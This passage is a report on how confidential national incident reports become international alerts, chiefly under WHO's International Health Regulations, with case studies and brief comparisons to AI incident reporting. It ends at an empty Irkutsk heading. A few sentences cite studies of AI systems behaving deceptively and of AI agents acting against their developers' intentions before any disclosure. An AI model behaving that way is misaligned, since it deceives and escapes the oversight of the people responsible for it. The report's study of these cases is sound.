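# How confidential national reports become international alerts in health, nuclear safety and AI

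## What has to happen before a confidential report becomes an international alert?

An international alert is a warning about a dangerous event that reaches people outside the country where the event happened. Governments have built standing systems for such warnings in a few fields. In health, the International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 196 states to report outbreaks and other health threats to the World Health Organization (WHO). The 1986 Early Notification Convention, centred on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers nuclear accidents. Reporting rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. The European Union and California now require developers to report certain serious incidents to public authorities, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, but a duty to report to one authority does not by itself ensure that other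 countries are warned.

Reports of this kind usually start in confidence. A firm writes to a regulator, or a hospital rings a ministry, and neither expects a foreign government to hear of it. Five steps lie between that private message and a warning in another country:

1. Detection: someone notices the event.
2. National report: the firm or local body that knows about it tells a national authority.
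3. International notification: the state reports the event to a receiving body, meaning an organisation such as WHO or the IAEA that takes in notifications and decides what to pass on, or directly to other governments.
4. Verification and assessment: the receiving body asks the affected state to confirm, deny or explain the report, and judges how serious the danger is.
5. Warning: the receiving body alerts other states, the public, or both.

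If nobody obstructs the process, a report can become an international alert within days. WHO staff give a worked example in Hamblion, Saad and colleagues' *Global public health intelligence* (2023). An analyst in Geneva finds a news article about unexpected deaths in "country X". The next day, WHO's local office confirms the story with the health ministry, and the state sends its own notification. A detailed risk assessment takes another two or three days, after which WHO decides to inform its member states. The steps have no fixed order, and in this example WHO had the story before the state notified it.

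### Who can stop the report, and why

Detection can fail even when nobody decides to hide anything. Instruments may be missing, and Gomez and colleagues point out that a reporting threshold is useless if it depends on data that nobody holds. The people on the spot may not understand what they are seeing. Others understand it but have signed confidentiality terms. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searched posts on the social network X for deceptive AI behaviour, gives such terms as one reason its count is almost certainly too low.

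The national report depends on a firm or local office, which often has the most to lose from reporting. A written account of what went wrong can become evidence of negligence in court. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, says that companies have buried forensic findings for this reason in cyber insurance, and expects the same to happen with AI. Fear of exposing trade secrets also discourages reporting. European aviation law offers a partial remedy: it makes reporting compulsory but provides for non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends this approach for security incidents involving AI agents.

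Local officials also have careers to protect. China's central government once set each province ceilings for accidental deaths, and officials in provinces that exceeded them found it harder to get promoted. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling, which suggests that someone was adjusting the figures.

After the Songhua River spill, reporting stalled at this level. On 13 November 2005 an explosion at a petrochemical plant in north-east China released about 100 tonnes of benzene, aniline and nitrobenzene into a river that flows towards Russia. According to Green (2009), in *Positive Spillover?*, factory officials denied that any pollutant had reached the water. For five days they and the local government apparently tried to manage the spill without telling Beijing, and drained reservoir water into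 the river to dilute it. China informed the United Nations on 26 November, by which time the slick had reached Harbin, a city of four million people. Procedure alone can also delay a report. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, a report marked "top secret" reportedly reached the provincial authorities three days late because nobody with permission to open it was available, as Lencucha and Bandara (2021) recount in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*.

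A national government then decides whether to notify other countries, and the effects on trade and travel usually weigh most in that decision. Lencucha and Bandara report that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during SARS, and that Mexico's exports of fresh and chilled pork to Japan fell by more than 60% after the 2009 influenza outbreak. The Ebola outbreak in West Africa reduced visits even to distant Kenya, so a government's neighbours may also urge it to keep quiet. Lencucha and Bandara conclude that silence is in many cases a rational response to these risks, though they do not excuse deliberate concealment.

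The best evidence on whether such costs change what governments report comes from meningitis. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, examined what 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1980 and 2002. In 1988, after an outbreak among pilgrims to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began to require a vaccine that many travellers could not afford, and a country that reported meningitis risked extra scrutiny of its pilgrims. In 1996 a new international scheme created the opposite incentive by offering subsidised vaccine to countries that could document an outbreak. An additional 5.0% of countries stopped reporting cases each year under the Saudi rule, relative to the earlier trend, while 6.2% more countries reported each year under the vaccine scheme.

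Reports of measles, which neither policy covered, showed no significant breaks of this kind. The fall after 1988 was also steepest in countries with little history of meningitis, where a claim of no cases was believable. The evidence for the rise is firmer than the evidence for the fall, which weakens after allowing for the measles trend. WHO also standardised its reporting method when the vaccine scheme began, and Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that data like these cannot prove cause.

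Health diplomats have long sought a bargain in which states announce disease early and, in return, other states limit measures that hurt the reporting state's trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this effort back to a conference in 1851. The second promise is less reliable. Lencucha and Bandara cite a finding that more than 30% of governments violated the official travel recommendations during the Ebola outbreak.

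Governments also withhold information for reasons that no trade guarantee would remove. One is embarrassment. When critics attacked its handling of SARS, the provincial government in southern China stopped reporting on the disease altogether. Another is military secrecy. After a rocket accident on 8 August 2019, Russian radiation stations stopped sending readings to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), a body in Vienna that monitors the world for nuclear explosions. In *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl*, experts told The Moscow Times that Russia probably wanted to keep other countries, above all the United States, from working out what had blown up. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

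Governments may also keep reports confidential for fear of helping attackers, a reason that is harder to dismiss as self-serving. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson use the term "adaptation costs" for the harm a discloser suffers when others learn from the disclosure and change their behaviour. After Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the Yugoslav wars, Serbian leaders went back to destroy the graves. A government that reports sabotage at a plant or a weakness in widely used software has a similar worry, because the details defenders need may also help the next attacker.

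The affected state can also delay an alert during verification, because it usually controls access to the site and the data. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) sent a team to the Songhua at China's invitation. UNEP's *The Songhua River Spill* (2005) reports that China's environment agency declined a request to include a public health expert. The team could not visit the plant, reached the affected cities only in the fourth week and took no samples of its own, so every measurement in its report came from Chinese officials. The receiving body can also drop a report. WHO's analysts discard some signals as irrelevant and watch others for a week or two before they decide.

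Finally, the receiving body's leadership must decide to issue the warning, and the affected state must consent if the rules require it. The body depends on its member states for money and cooperation, and outsiders know this. *The WHO Disease Outbreak News during the Covid-19 pandemic* notes that a decision to publish or not to publish can prompt speculation about political pressure.

### Warning governments and warning everyone

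A state-only alert is a warning that the receiving body sends to governments in confidence, while a public alert is one that it publishes. WHO issues both, through a closed website for national contact points and a public bulletin called Disease Outbreak News. The closed posting generally comes first (Lata, Saad Duque and colleagues, *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*, 2024), and the public notice may leave out some of what governments have read. A public notice also needs more clearance. WHO sends the closed text to the affected state's contact point to check for accuracy, while a public notice goes through roughly 10 to 50 people, according to a 2023 presentation by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas.

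A system can share data quickly and widely among governments without being able to release it to the public. After the Fukushima reactor accident in March 2011, the CTBTO's stations measured radioactive particles across the Asia-Pacific region, and the organisation sent the results to its member states every day. It could not publish them because its members had never given it a mandate to release such data for nuclear accidents, as Butler reported in *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*. The CTBTO said that 120 states and experts at more than 1,200 institutions were using its data, and it began sharing with the IAEA and WHO after both asked on 17 March. A resident of Tokyo received nothing from it directly and depended on a government to pass the information on. Austria planned to publish summaries, based on its own view of what it was entitled to do with the data.

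The gap is sometimes deliberate, because confidentiality is often what persuades a state or firm to report. Carnegie and Carson argue that states and firms with sensitive information tend to withhold it if the only alternative is to go public. An international organisation that can keep secrets gives them another option, because it can check the details in private and release only its conclusions. Almost half of the international organisations in their data have some procedure of this kind. They study evidence that someone has broken a rule, which a state may be eager to share. An accident report mostly incriminates the sender, so the case for confidentiality is if anything stronger there. But confidentiality reduces openness, and governments can still choose which secrets to hand over. A body that published everything it received would issue prompt public alerts, but governments would tell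 it little that newspapers had not already reported.

### Three powers and an invented accident

How much a receiving body can do when a government won't cooperate depends mostly on three powers: using unofficial sources, demanding an answer from that government, and publishing without its consent. Unofficial sources are any sources other than the government of the affected state, such as media, laboratories, aid groups or another state.

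Suppose a tank at a chemical plant fails on a Monday night and spills a toxic solvent into a river. The solvent will cross a border on Friday, and the first town on the other side gets its drinking water from the river. One of the plant's production lines supplies the army.

In the first case, the receiving body has none of the three powers. The night shift detects the leak within the hour. On a lawyer's advice, the manager reports it as a small spill, already contained, and the district governor, who is hoping for promotion, sends nothing to the capital. By Wednesday the ministry has heard rumours, but it is worried about the army contract and notifies nobody. Without a notification, the receiving body has nothing to verify. The town downstream finds out on Friday, when the leak reaches its tap water.

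If the body can use unofficial sources, its analysts can open a file on Tuesday evening, after a doctor near the plant posts about patients with burnt throats and an aid group forwards photographs of dead fish. They still do not know which chemical escaped or how much, and a water engineer can do little with a warning that vague. The larger effect may be on the ministry, which now has to assume that the story will come out. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* argues similarly that WHO's access to non-governmental sources reduced the incentive to hide outbreaks, as SARS demonstrated.

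If the body can also demand an answer, it writes to the capital on Wednesday morning with a deadline of 24 hours. The ministry must then ask the governor, and the governor must ask the plant. Whoever signs the reply now takes a risk by repeating a falsehood that was convenient on Monday. If a truthful answer arrives on Thursday, the body can send the neighbouring government the name and quantity of the solvent in a state-only alert, and the town shuts its intake with a day to spare. If the state denies everything, the body has a denial that conflicts with a doctor's post, and it cannot enter the plant to find out which is true. That would require a further power, the right of entry, which an expert panel sought for WHO after Covid-19, according to PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts*.

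Or the state may admit the spill but insist on silence. If the body can still tell other governments, the town across the border is safe as long as its own government acts. The villagers on the near side remain at risk. They draw water from wells along the bank, and officials have told them that the pumps are off for repairs. Green writes that the city gave a similar excuse in Harbin. Only a public alert would reach the villagers, and the body would have to publish it without the state's consent. The Independent Panel asked for this power for WHO in *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention and response*. WHO would publish at once, "without needing to seek approval", in the wording of the copy on PreventionWeb. The panel's co-chair Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, said that sensitivities about sovereignty should not delay a warning about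 a new pathogen.

If an international body publishes over a state's objection, the state may expect exposure again and notify later the next time, or not at all. This is less likely where unofficial sources are good, because a state that cannot hide an accident loses little by reporting it. A body that could publish but had no sources of its own would depend on reports from the same governments it would embarrass by publishing.

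All three powers also need the event to leave some trace outside the site where it happened. A solvent released from a factory kills fish, but a failure inside a company's computers may leave nothing for an outsider to find. Sometimes, though, there is public evidence. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, describes a dataset that the research group Transluce built from public material outside the developer's control. The dataset moved the earliest known activity by the AI agents concerned from May back to March, two months before any incident that developers had disclosed, and possibly to November 2025.

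## How can WHO act on a report that the affected state has not made?

Since 2007 the International Health Regulations have allowed WHO to act on a newspaper article, a doctor's email or another government's report, and to demand an answer from the affected state. WHO can then warn other governments, and in some circumstances the public, without that state's consent. But it must first ask the state about the report, and it has no right to enter the country to check.

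### Before and after SARS

The older rules gave WHO much less information to act on. PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) recounts that WHO's members adopted them in 1969 to cover six diseases, and by 1981 had cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague. Governments had no duty to report outbreaks of any other disease, and WHO relied on official notifications for the listed ones. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, called for a substantial revision, which was still unfinished in 2003.

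SARS made the revision urgent. The disease was new when it appeared in southern China in November 2002, so it was not on the Regulations' list and China was not required to report it. WHO picked up unofficial reports of a deadly pneumonia in February 2003 and issued a global alert in March, although the Regulations did not provide for one. In May, the Assembly endorsed the practice in a resolution that asked the Director-General to take account of unofficial reports, check them and, when necessary, alert other countries after informing the government concerned.

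The new treaty, WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), made the use of unofficial sources permanent but required WHO to consult the affected state and try to obtain verification. Under the resolution, WHO had been asked only to inform the state. The treaty also replaced the list with broad definitions. A disease is any illness that could do significant harm, "irrespective of origin or source", so illness caused by chemical leaks or radioactive contamination counts. An event includes an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so a laboratory breach can qualify before anyone falls ill.

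Member states amended the treaty in 2024, and the amended version has bound most of them since 19 September 2025. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) prints the text with each change marked.

### What the state must report, and when

Each state designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends notifications on the state's behalf. Article 6 requires the state to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, and Annex 1 allows the national authorities 48 hours to assess an urgent one. A ministry can therefore take three days from first hearing of an outbreak and still be on time. Local health workers are supposed to report the outbreak upwards immediately, but any delay in a provincial office adds to the three days.

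Annex 2 contains the test that the state must apply. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza is always notifiable. For other events the state answers four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

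The state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. This threshold is low, and the non-binding examples printed with the questions lower it further. Cases among health staff count towards a serious impact, and an unknown cause makes an event unusual. The answer to the fourth question is yes if foreign officials or the international media have asked for more information. A ministry that hopes to keep an unexplained illness quiet may therefore have to notify WHO once a foreign journalist asks about it.

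Articles 7 and 8 cover cases where a state might argue that the ordinary procedure does not apply. If a state has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may amount to an international emergency, Article 7 requires it to give WHO all relevant public health information, whatever the cause, including a laboratory accident or a crime. Article 8 covers events that do not require notification, especially those about which too little is known to answer the four questions. The state should keep WHO advised and consult it, and WHO protects these communications as it would a formal notification.

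In an invented example, a hospital in a port city admits eleven people with severe pneumonia on day 1, three of them nurses, and cannot find the cause. The news reaches the health ministry at noon on day 3, so the ministry has until noon on day 5 to assess it and until noon on day 6 to notify WHO. The sick nurses and the unknown cause already justify answering yes to two of the assessment questions. But the ministry is worried about the port's trade, an official marks the file "under investigation", and the focal point sends nothing. If the ministry had really been in doubt, it should have consulted WHO under Article 8.

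### When WHO hears it from someone else

Article 5.4 requires WHO to look for events itself instead of waiting for governments to report them. In an average month, its staff scan about 60,000 pieces of information, find about 1,000 relevant signals and identify 35 new events from these, according to Hamblion in *IHR Operational Processes*.

On the evening of day 5, one of the hospital's nurses describes the ward on social media, and a WHO analyst finds the post. Article 9 lets WHO take the post into account, but WHO must assess it by normal epidemiological standards and tell the government what it has found. Before "taking any action" on the post, WHO must also consult the government and attempt to obtain verification. WHO only has to try, so a government cannot block it by ignoring its messages. But the treaty does not define "action", and a cautious WHO official could read the word broadly.

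Article 9 protects informants less than they might expect. WHO must normally share the information it receives with the states, and it may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". The treaty does not list what counts as a justification. A nurse who fears for her job seems to have a strong case, but WHO decides. Withholding her name may not protect her much if only a few people work on the ward.

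Other governments can also be sources. A state that receives evidence of a health risk abroad that could spread internationally must inform WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. This duty covers only risks evident from imported or exported human cases, disease-carrying animals or insects, or contaminated goods. A government that learns of a foreign outbreak from its spies, before any of these has crossed a border, has no duty to report it under this rule.

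At noon on day 6, WHO sends the ministry a request for verification under Article 10. The ministry then has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide whatever public health information is available. In 2022, 66% of replies came in 24 to 48 hours, according to Hamblion's figures. Article 10 also requires WHO to offer collaboration, and WHO sends this offer with the request. The offer can include international experts to help the national authorities assess the outbreak on site, but they come only if the state agrees.

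The ministry answers at 11:00 on day 7, an hour early. It confirms eleven cases of pneumonia and says that tests are continuing, that it sees no cause for alarm and that it will consider the offer of help.

Article 10.4 applies when a state does not accept such an offer. If the magnitude of the risk justifies it, WHO should share the information it has with other states, taking the affected state's views into account. WHO can do this even if the state objects. A late or misleading answer does not by itself trigger the provision. The state has no deadline for accepting the offer, so WHO has to judge when delay has become refusal. A government can also avoid triggering the provision by accepting the offer and then preventing the visiting experts from doing their work.

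A state that misses these deadlines or answers falsely faces no penalty under the Regulations. Under Article 56, states are to settle disputes with each other through negotiation or mediation, or through arbitration if they accept it. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the Health Assembly, of which that state is a member.

### Telling governments and telling the public

Article 11 requires WHO to send all states, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. WHO does this mainly through a closed website, the Event Information Site. Postings there describe the situation and the national response, and give WHO's own risk assessment and advice. Hamblion reports monthly averages of ten postings on the site and five notices in the public Disease Outbreak News.

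The duty to inform governments has an important exception. WHO may not make information generally available to other states if it came from a state's notification or consultation, or from another state's report of a risk that had crossed a border. The restriction falls away if the states concerned agree, or if any of these conditions is met:

- the Director-General has determined that the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC);
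- WHO has confirmed that the infection or contamination has spread internationally;
- there is evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed, or that the affected state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the movement of travellers or goods that may be affected calls for immediate international control measures.

The restriction on sharing does not cover unofficial reports, so WHO can pass on a nurse's post sooner than a ministry's own figures. This gives a hesitant government a reason to notify, because a state that reports an outbreak promptly and contains it at home may be able to keep the matter between itself and WHO, an assurance it would not have if it stayed silent. It is less clear whether the restriction covers a state's reply to a verification request. The restriction does not list Article 10, but that article refers back to the assessment under Article 6, so a state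 could argue that its reply deserves the same protection.

In the port outbreak, WHO can warn other governments on the afternoon of day 7. It has consulted the ministry, and it can describe an unexplained pneumonia based on the nurse's post. A cautious lawyer would leave out the ministry's figures. On day 8 a neighbouring country finds the same illness in a sailor arriving from the port, and reports the case to WHO on day 9. On day 10 laboratory results link him to the hospital. WHO has now confirmed international spread, so it can give governments all the information it has. It must consult the ministry before sharing it, but does not need the ministry's agreement.

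Publishing is harder, because Article 11.4 sets three conditions for the restricted kind of information. WHO must already have made the information available to governments in accordance with the Regulations, other information about the same event must already be public, and there must be a need for "authoritative and independent information". The affected state has a right to be consulted but cannot veto publication. WHO may therefore publish a government's own figures over that government's objection to confirm or correct what is already public, but it cannot be the first to make the event public.

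Article 11 does not explicitly permit or forbid WHO to publish information from unofficial sources. It only directs WHO to send governments, in confidence, the information they need. The lack of an explicit rule matters little for a newspaper article, which anyone can read, but more for a private email from a doctor. A cautious WHO would probably treat "in confidence" as covering the email too.

On the evening of day 10 a news agency reports the sailor's illness, and on day 11 WHO publishes a notice in Disease Outbreak News despite the ministry's protests. If no journalist had found the story, WHO could have briefed every government, but under Article 11.4 it could not have published the ministry's figures, and people in the port city would have had to rely on the ministry for information.

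### Declaring an emergency over an objection

A PHEIC declaration by the Director-General is the only public warning that does not depend on earlier press coverage. The treaty defines a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. States reported nearly 5,000 events to WHO between 2007 and 2022, but by Hamblion's count Directors-General declared only seven emergencies in those years.

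A Director-General who believes that an emergency is under way must first consult the affected state. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts, what measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, they follow the procedure in Article 49. The committee meets, by video if necessary, and the state may present its case but may not ask for a postponement to do so. The committee then advises the Director-General, who decides whether there is an emergency.

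The affected state has some influence over the committee. Under Article 48, the Director-General chooses the members, mostly from a standing roster to which every state can have one expert appointed. The members should include at least one expert nominated by an affected state. However, one member cannot block the committee's advice, and the Director-General must consider that advice but need not follow it. The Director-General can therefore legally declare an emergency even if both the affected state and the committee object.

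After a declaration, the Director-General must tell all states about it and the committee's views, then make the information and recommendations public. The declaration also allows WHO to share what the state reported in confidence. The treaty defines the Director-General's "temporary recommendations" as non-binding advice, so the declaration does not put WHO in charge of the response. The recommendations expire after three months unless extended.

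Evidence is the main difficulty, because the affected state may be the only party able to test the patients. The Director-General must weigh that state's information along with the available science and the risk of spread. At noon on day 11, the Director-General tells the ministry that the pneumonia looks like an international emergency. The ministry disagrees, and the 48 hours for reaching agreement run out at noon on day 13. The ministry had asked for an extra week, but the committee meets on day 14, and the Director-General declares the emergency that evening.

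By then more than eight days have passed since the ministry should have notified WHO. The treaty's waiting periods account for three of them, one day for the verification reply and two for the attempt to agree. WHO spent most of the rest waiting for proof that the illness had left the country. The Director-General could legally have opened the 48-hour consultation on day 7, but few expert committees would have supported a declaration when there were eleven patients in one hospital and no known case abroad.

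### What the 2024 amendments changed

The Covid-19 pandemic persuaded many governments that these rules were too slow. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad package of changes, and submissions from other states brought the total to more than 300 proposals. The Health Assembly adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, in its resolution *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024).

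The American package would have given WHO more power to act when a state did not report. It would have deleted the sentence in Article 9 that requires WHO to consult the state and seek verification before acting on an unofficial report. It would also have amended Article 10 to give the state 48 hours to accept an offer of collaboration. If the state did not accept in that time, WHO would have had to share its information with other governments immediately, provided the risk was large enough. Negotiators dropped both changes. They also rejected an "early action alert" for events that fell short of an emergency but still needed WHO's advice.

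The 48-hour limit is probably the most serious loss, because it would have stopped a government from stalling by claiming it was still considering the offer. In the port outbreak, the ministry's time would have run out at noon on day 8. WHO would then have had to decide whether the risk justified sharing, without waiting for the sick sailor's test results.

The remaining amendments to Articles 8 to 11 mostly change the "may" of the 2005 text to "should". WHO should now share information with other states when the affected state does not accept help, and a state with an event it need not notify should now consult WHO in a timely manner. Article 9 is unchanged, as are the conditions for publication in Article 11. Annex 2 has a more concrete change, as it now names clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events that a state must assess with the four questions.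 The eleven patients in the port would fit that description.

The most prominent addition is a level of alert above the PHEIC, the "pandemic emergency". CIDRAP's *WHA approves new IHR amendments, resets timeline for pandemic agreement negotiations* gives one reason for it. The Independent Panel had found that a PHEIC was the highest alert WHO could issue in early 2020, and that many countries did not react until WHO used the word "pandemic" months later. The new category covers only communicable diseases that are spreading widely across several states, overwhelming their health systems and disrupting society or the economy, or are at high risk of doing so. The event must also require a coordinated response across whole governments, and the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency only if the event already qualifies as a PHEIC. The new category may prompt governments to react sooner,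 but it gives WHO no new way to learn about an outbreak that a state is hiding.

Other changes require each state to have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations, and create a financing mechanism meant to help poorer countries pay for, among other things, the ability to detect and report outbreaks. A committee of all the member states will oversee implementation, but the Regulations make it "non-punitive", so it cannot penalise a government that failed to report. Its first meeting was scheduled for 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, objected that the committee's draft terms of reference would weaken governments' oversight of WHO's staff.

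### Who is bound by which version

Amendments to the Regulations need no ratification and bind every party that does not reject them in time. The Director-General notified states of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024, and they took effect a year later. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a 2026 slide deck by WHO staff members Shideed and Barragán Montes, reports the amendments' status for the 197 parties, including Palestine, which joined in December 2025.

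| Version in force | Parties | Which |
|---|---|---|
| With the 2024 amendments | 184 | All others |
| Without the 2024 amendments | 9 | Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czech Republic, Israel, Italy, Philippines, United States |
| Without the 2022 or 2024 amendments | 4 | Iran, Netherlands, New Zealand, Slovakia |

The last four had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the waiting period for later changes, so the 2024 amendments were not due to take effect for them until 19 September 2026. The Netherlands rejected the 2024 amendments as well. Several governments in the table rejected the amendments only because their parliaments had not yet approved them, and Canada has since accepted them.

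In HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), the US health department and the State Department objected on political grounds, arguing that the changes would let WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions" and other measures. The treaty does not support this reading, because the 2005 text defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice and the amendments did not change that definition. The rejections also make little practical difference for an unreported outbreak. Whichever version binds the affected state, WHO can use unofficial sources, request verification within 24 hours and declare an emergency over the state's objection.

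Leaving WHO could matter more. The United States began a twelve-month withdrawal in January 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). It missed the Health Assembly for the first time in May 2026, as EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reports, and its voting rights were suspended over unpaid dues. Argentina has also withdrawn. States outside WHO can be parties to the Regulations and can leave them on six months' notice, but the Regulations contain no express rule for a member that quits WHO. Shideed and Barragán Montes still count both countries as parties. If either ceased to be one, WHO could still collect unofficial reports of outbreaks there, but that country's government would have no duty under the Regulations to answer WHO's questions.

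## Has the WHO route worked when governments were slow or silent?

The WHO route has partly worked. In the best-documented cases since 2014, WHO usually heard of an outbreak soon after the first unofficial reports, and it has twice published a warning that the government disputed. WHO has been much less successful at getting facts that only the government held. Its leaders have also waited when they already knew enough to act.

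The table gives the main dates for five cases. A dash marks a step without a clear public date.

| Case | First unofficial signal | WHO's request | State's reply | Public notice | Emergency declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, Guinea, 2014 | 14 March | – | Notified WHO by 23 March | 23 March | 8 August |
| Suspected Ebola, Tanzania, 2019 | 10 September | – | 14 September (denial) | 21 September | No |
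| Covid-19, Wuhan, 2019–20 | 30 December | 1 January | 3 January | 5 January | 30 January |
| Marburg, Tanzania, 2025 | 10 January | – | 15 January (denial), 20 January (confirmation) | 14 January | No |
| Unexplained pneumonia, Irkutsk, 2026 | 2 October | 3 October | 6 October | 10 October | No |

### Ebola in 2014 and 2026

The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic, a small child in a Guinean village, fell ill in December 2013. Davies (2017) recounts in *Infectious Disease Outbreak Response* that health workers suspected cholera and then Lassa fever, both common in Guinea, and that no laboratory in the province could test for Ebola. On 14 March 2014 a Guinean news site reported a strange fever in the town of Macenta. The Pasteur Institute in France identified Ebola about a week later, and WHO published a notice on 23 March, when the death count was 29.

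Up to then the delay came mostly from ignorance, but afterwards the government played the outbreak down. It agreed to publish only laboratory-confirmed cases, so neighbouring countries saw a fraction of the likely total. The aid group Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objected, and the president accused it of exaggerating to raise money. Davies cites an MSF epidemiologist who said that WHO's representatives were in the room when the government insisted on this limit, and did not tell it of its duty to warn people.

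WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, 138 days after its first notice, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in March 2015 show that senior officials discussed a declaration in June but held back, partly because they feared angering the affected governments and hurting their economies. A review panel that WHO appointed in 2015 found that the organization had not listened to MSF's early warnings. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

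WHO moved far faster in 2026. On 5 May it received an alert about an unknown illness in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that had killed four health workers in four days, according to WHO's *EBOLA BUNDIBUGYO VIRUS DISEASE OUTBREAK* (2026). On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola, and the government declared the outbreak the same day. WHO announced an international emergency two days later in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

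It was still too late to contain the virus. ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026) reports that genetic sequencing indicates the outbreak began in February. Health workers had attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid, and the first tests were for the more common Ebola virus. By 17 November the country had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). AllAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026) faults the Congolese authorities' response, but there is little sign that they were hiding an outbreak they had recognised, so stronger powers over reluctant governments would not have prevented the three-month delay.

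### Two denials in Tanzania

Tanzania tested WHO's powers more directly in 2019. On 10 September WHO learned from unofficial sources that a woman suspected of having Ebola had died in Dar es Salaam. Further unofficial reports said that she had tested positive and that officials had quarantined her contacts. The reports were plausible because neighbouring Congo was in the middle of an Ebola epidemic. On 14 September the government told WHO that there was no Ebola in Tanzania. It did not share clinical details or test results, despite repeated requests, and it declined to have a laboratory abroad repeat the tests.

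On 21 September WHO published a notice that set out both the unofficial reports and the denial, and said it had too little information to identify the cause of the illness. The Regulations do not cover publishing such reports, and WHO published these even though the government had flatly denied them. Tanzania summoned WHO's representative to explain. No Ebola outbreak followed, so the government may have been right about the disease. But other countries had to plan for days around a possible Ebola case that one set of laboratory results might have ruled out.

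The second dispute ended differently. On 10 January 2025 sources in Tanzania told WHO about suspected cases of Marburg, a close relative of Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. WHO told its member states, then published a public notice on 14 January that listed nine suspected cases and eight deaths. The health minister replied the next day that all samples had tested negative. On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan, standing beside WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, announced a confirmed case. Tanzania declared the outbreak over in March, after ten confirmed or probable cases, all fatal.

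Publicity let hospitals in neighbouring Rwanda and Uganda look for Marburg six days before Tanzania confirmed it. It is unclear whether publicity also forced the admission. The dates fit, but Hassan said that further testing had found the case, and the earlier denial may have been an honest report of negative results. WHO and the government were cooperating within a week despite their public dispute.

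### Wuhan

On 30 December 2019, internal notices from Wuhan's health commission about an unexplained pneumonia leaked onto social media. ProMED, an email service through which doctors and others share news of outbreaks, circulated the story. The next day, WHO staff in Geneva picked up the ProMED post, and WHO's office in China found a public bulletin on the commission's website. China had not notified WHO, which asked for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, a day later than the rules allow. WHO published an alert on 5 January, six days after the leak.

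The contents of that alert were a bigger problem than its timing. WHO reported 44 patients and passed on Chinese investigators' preliminary view that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm such transmission until 20 January. The Associated Press reported in June 2020 that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, but China released no sequence until another laboratory published one on 11 January. WHO could ask for this information but could not enter a laboratory to get it. Wuhan police were also reprimanding doctors. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the illness in a private chat group, signed a police statement on 3 January admitting that he had spread untruths.

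WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Tedros declared one on 30 January, when the virus had reached 18 other countries.

The Independent Panel, which reviewed the international response, concluded in May 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It found that the Regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action", because WHO must consult and verify while a respiratory virus spreads in days. The Panel said WHO should have assumed from the start that a new respiratory illness could pass between people, and warned governments of this. A separate committee that reviewed the Regulations for WHO the same year placed more of the blame on states for not carrying out rules they had already accepted.

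The panel's account gives some support to that second view. The panel called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen, although WHO had already declared an emergency. A declaration eight days earlier would have helped only governments prepared to act on it. The missing information about transmission probably mattered more, since a health ministry that reads there is "no evidence" of spread between people has little reason to prepare its hospitals.

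### Irkutsk, October 2026

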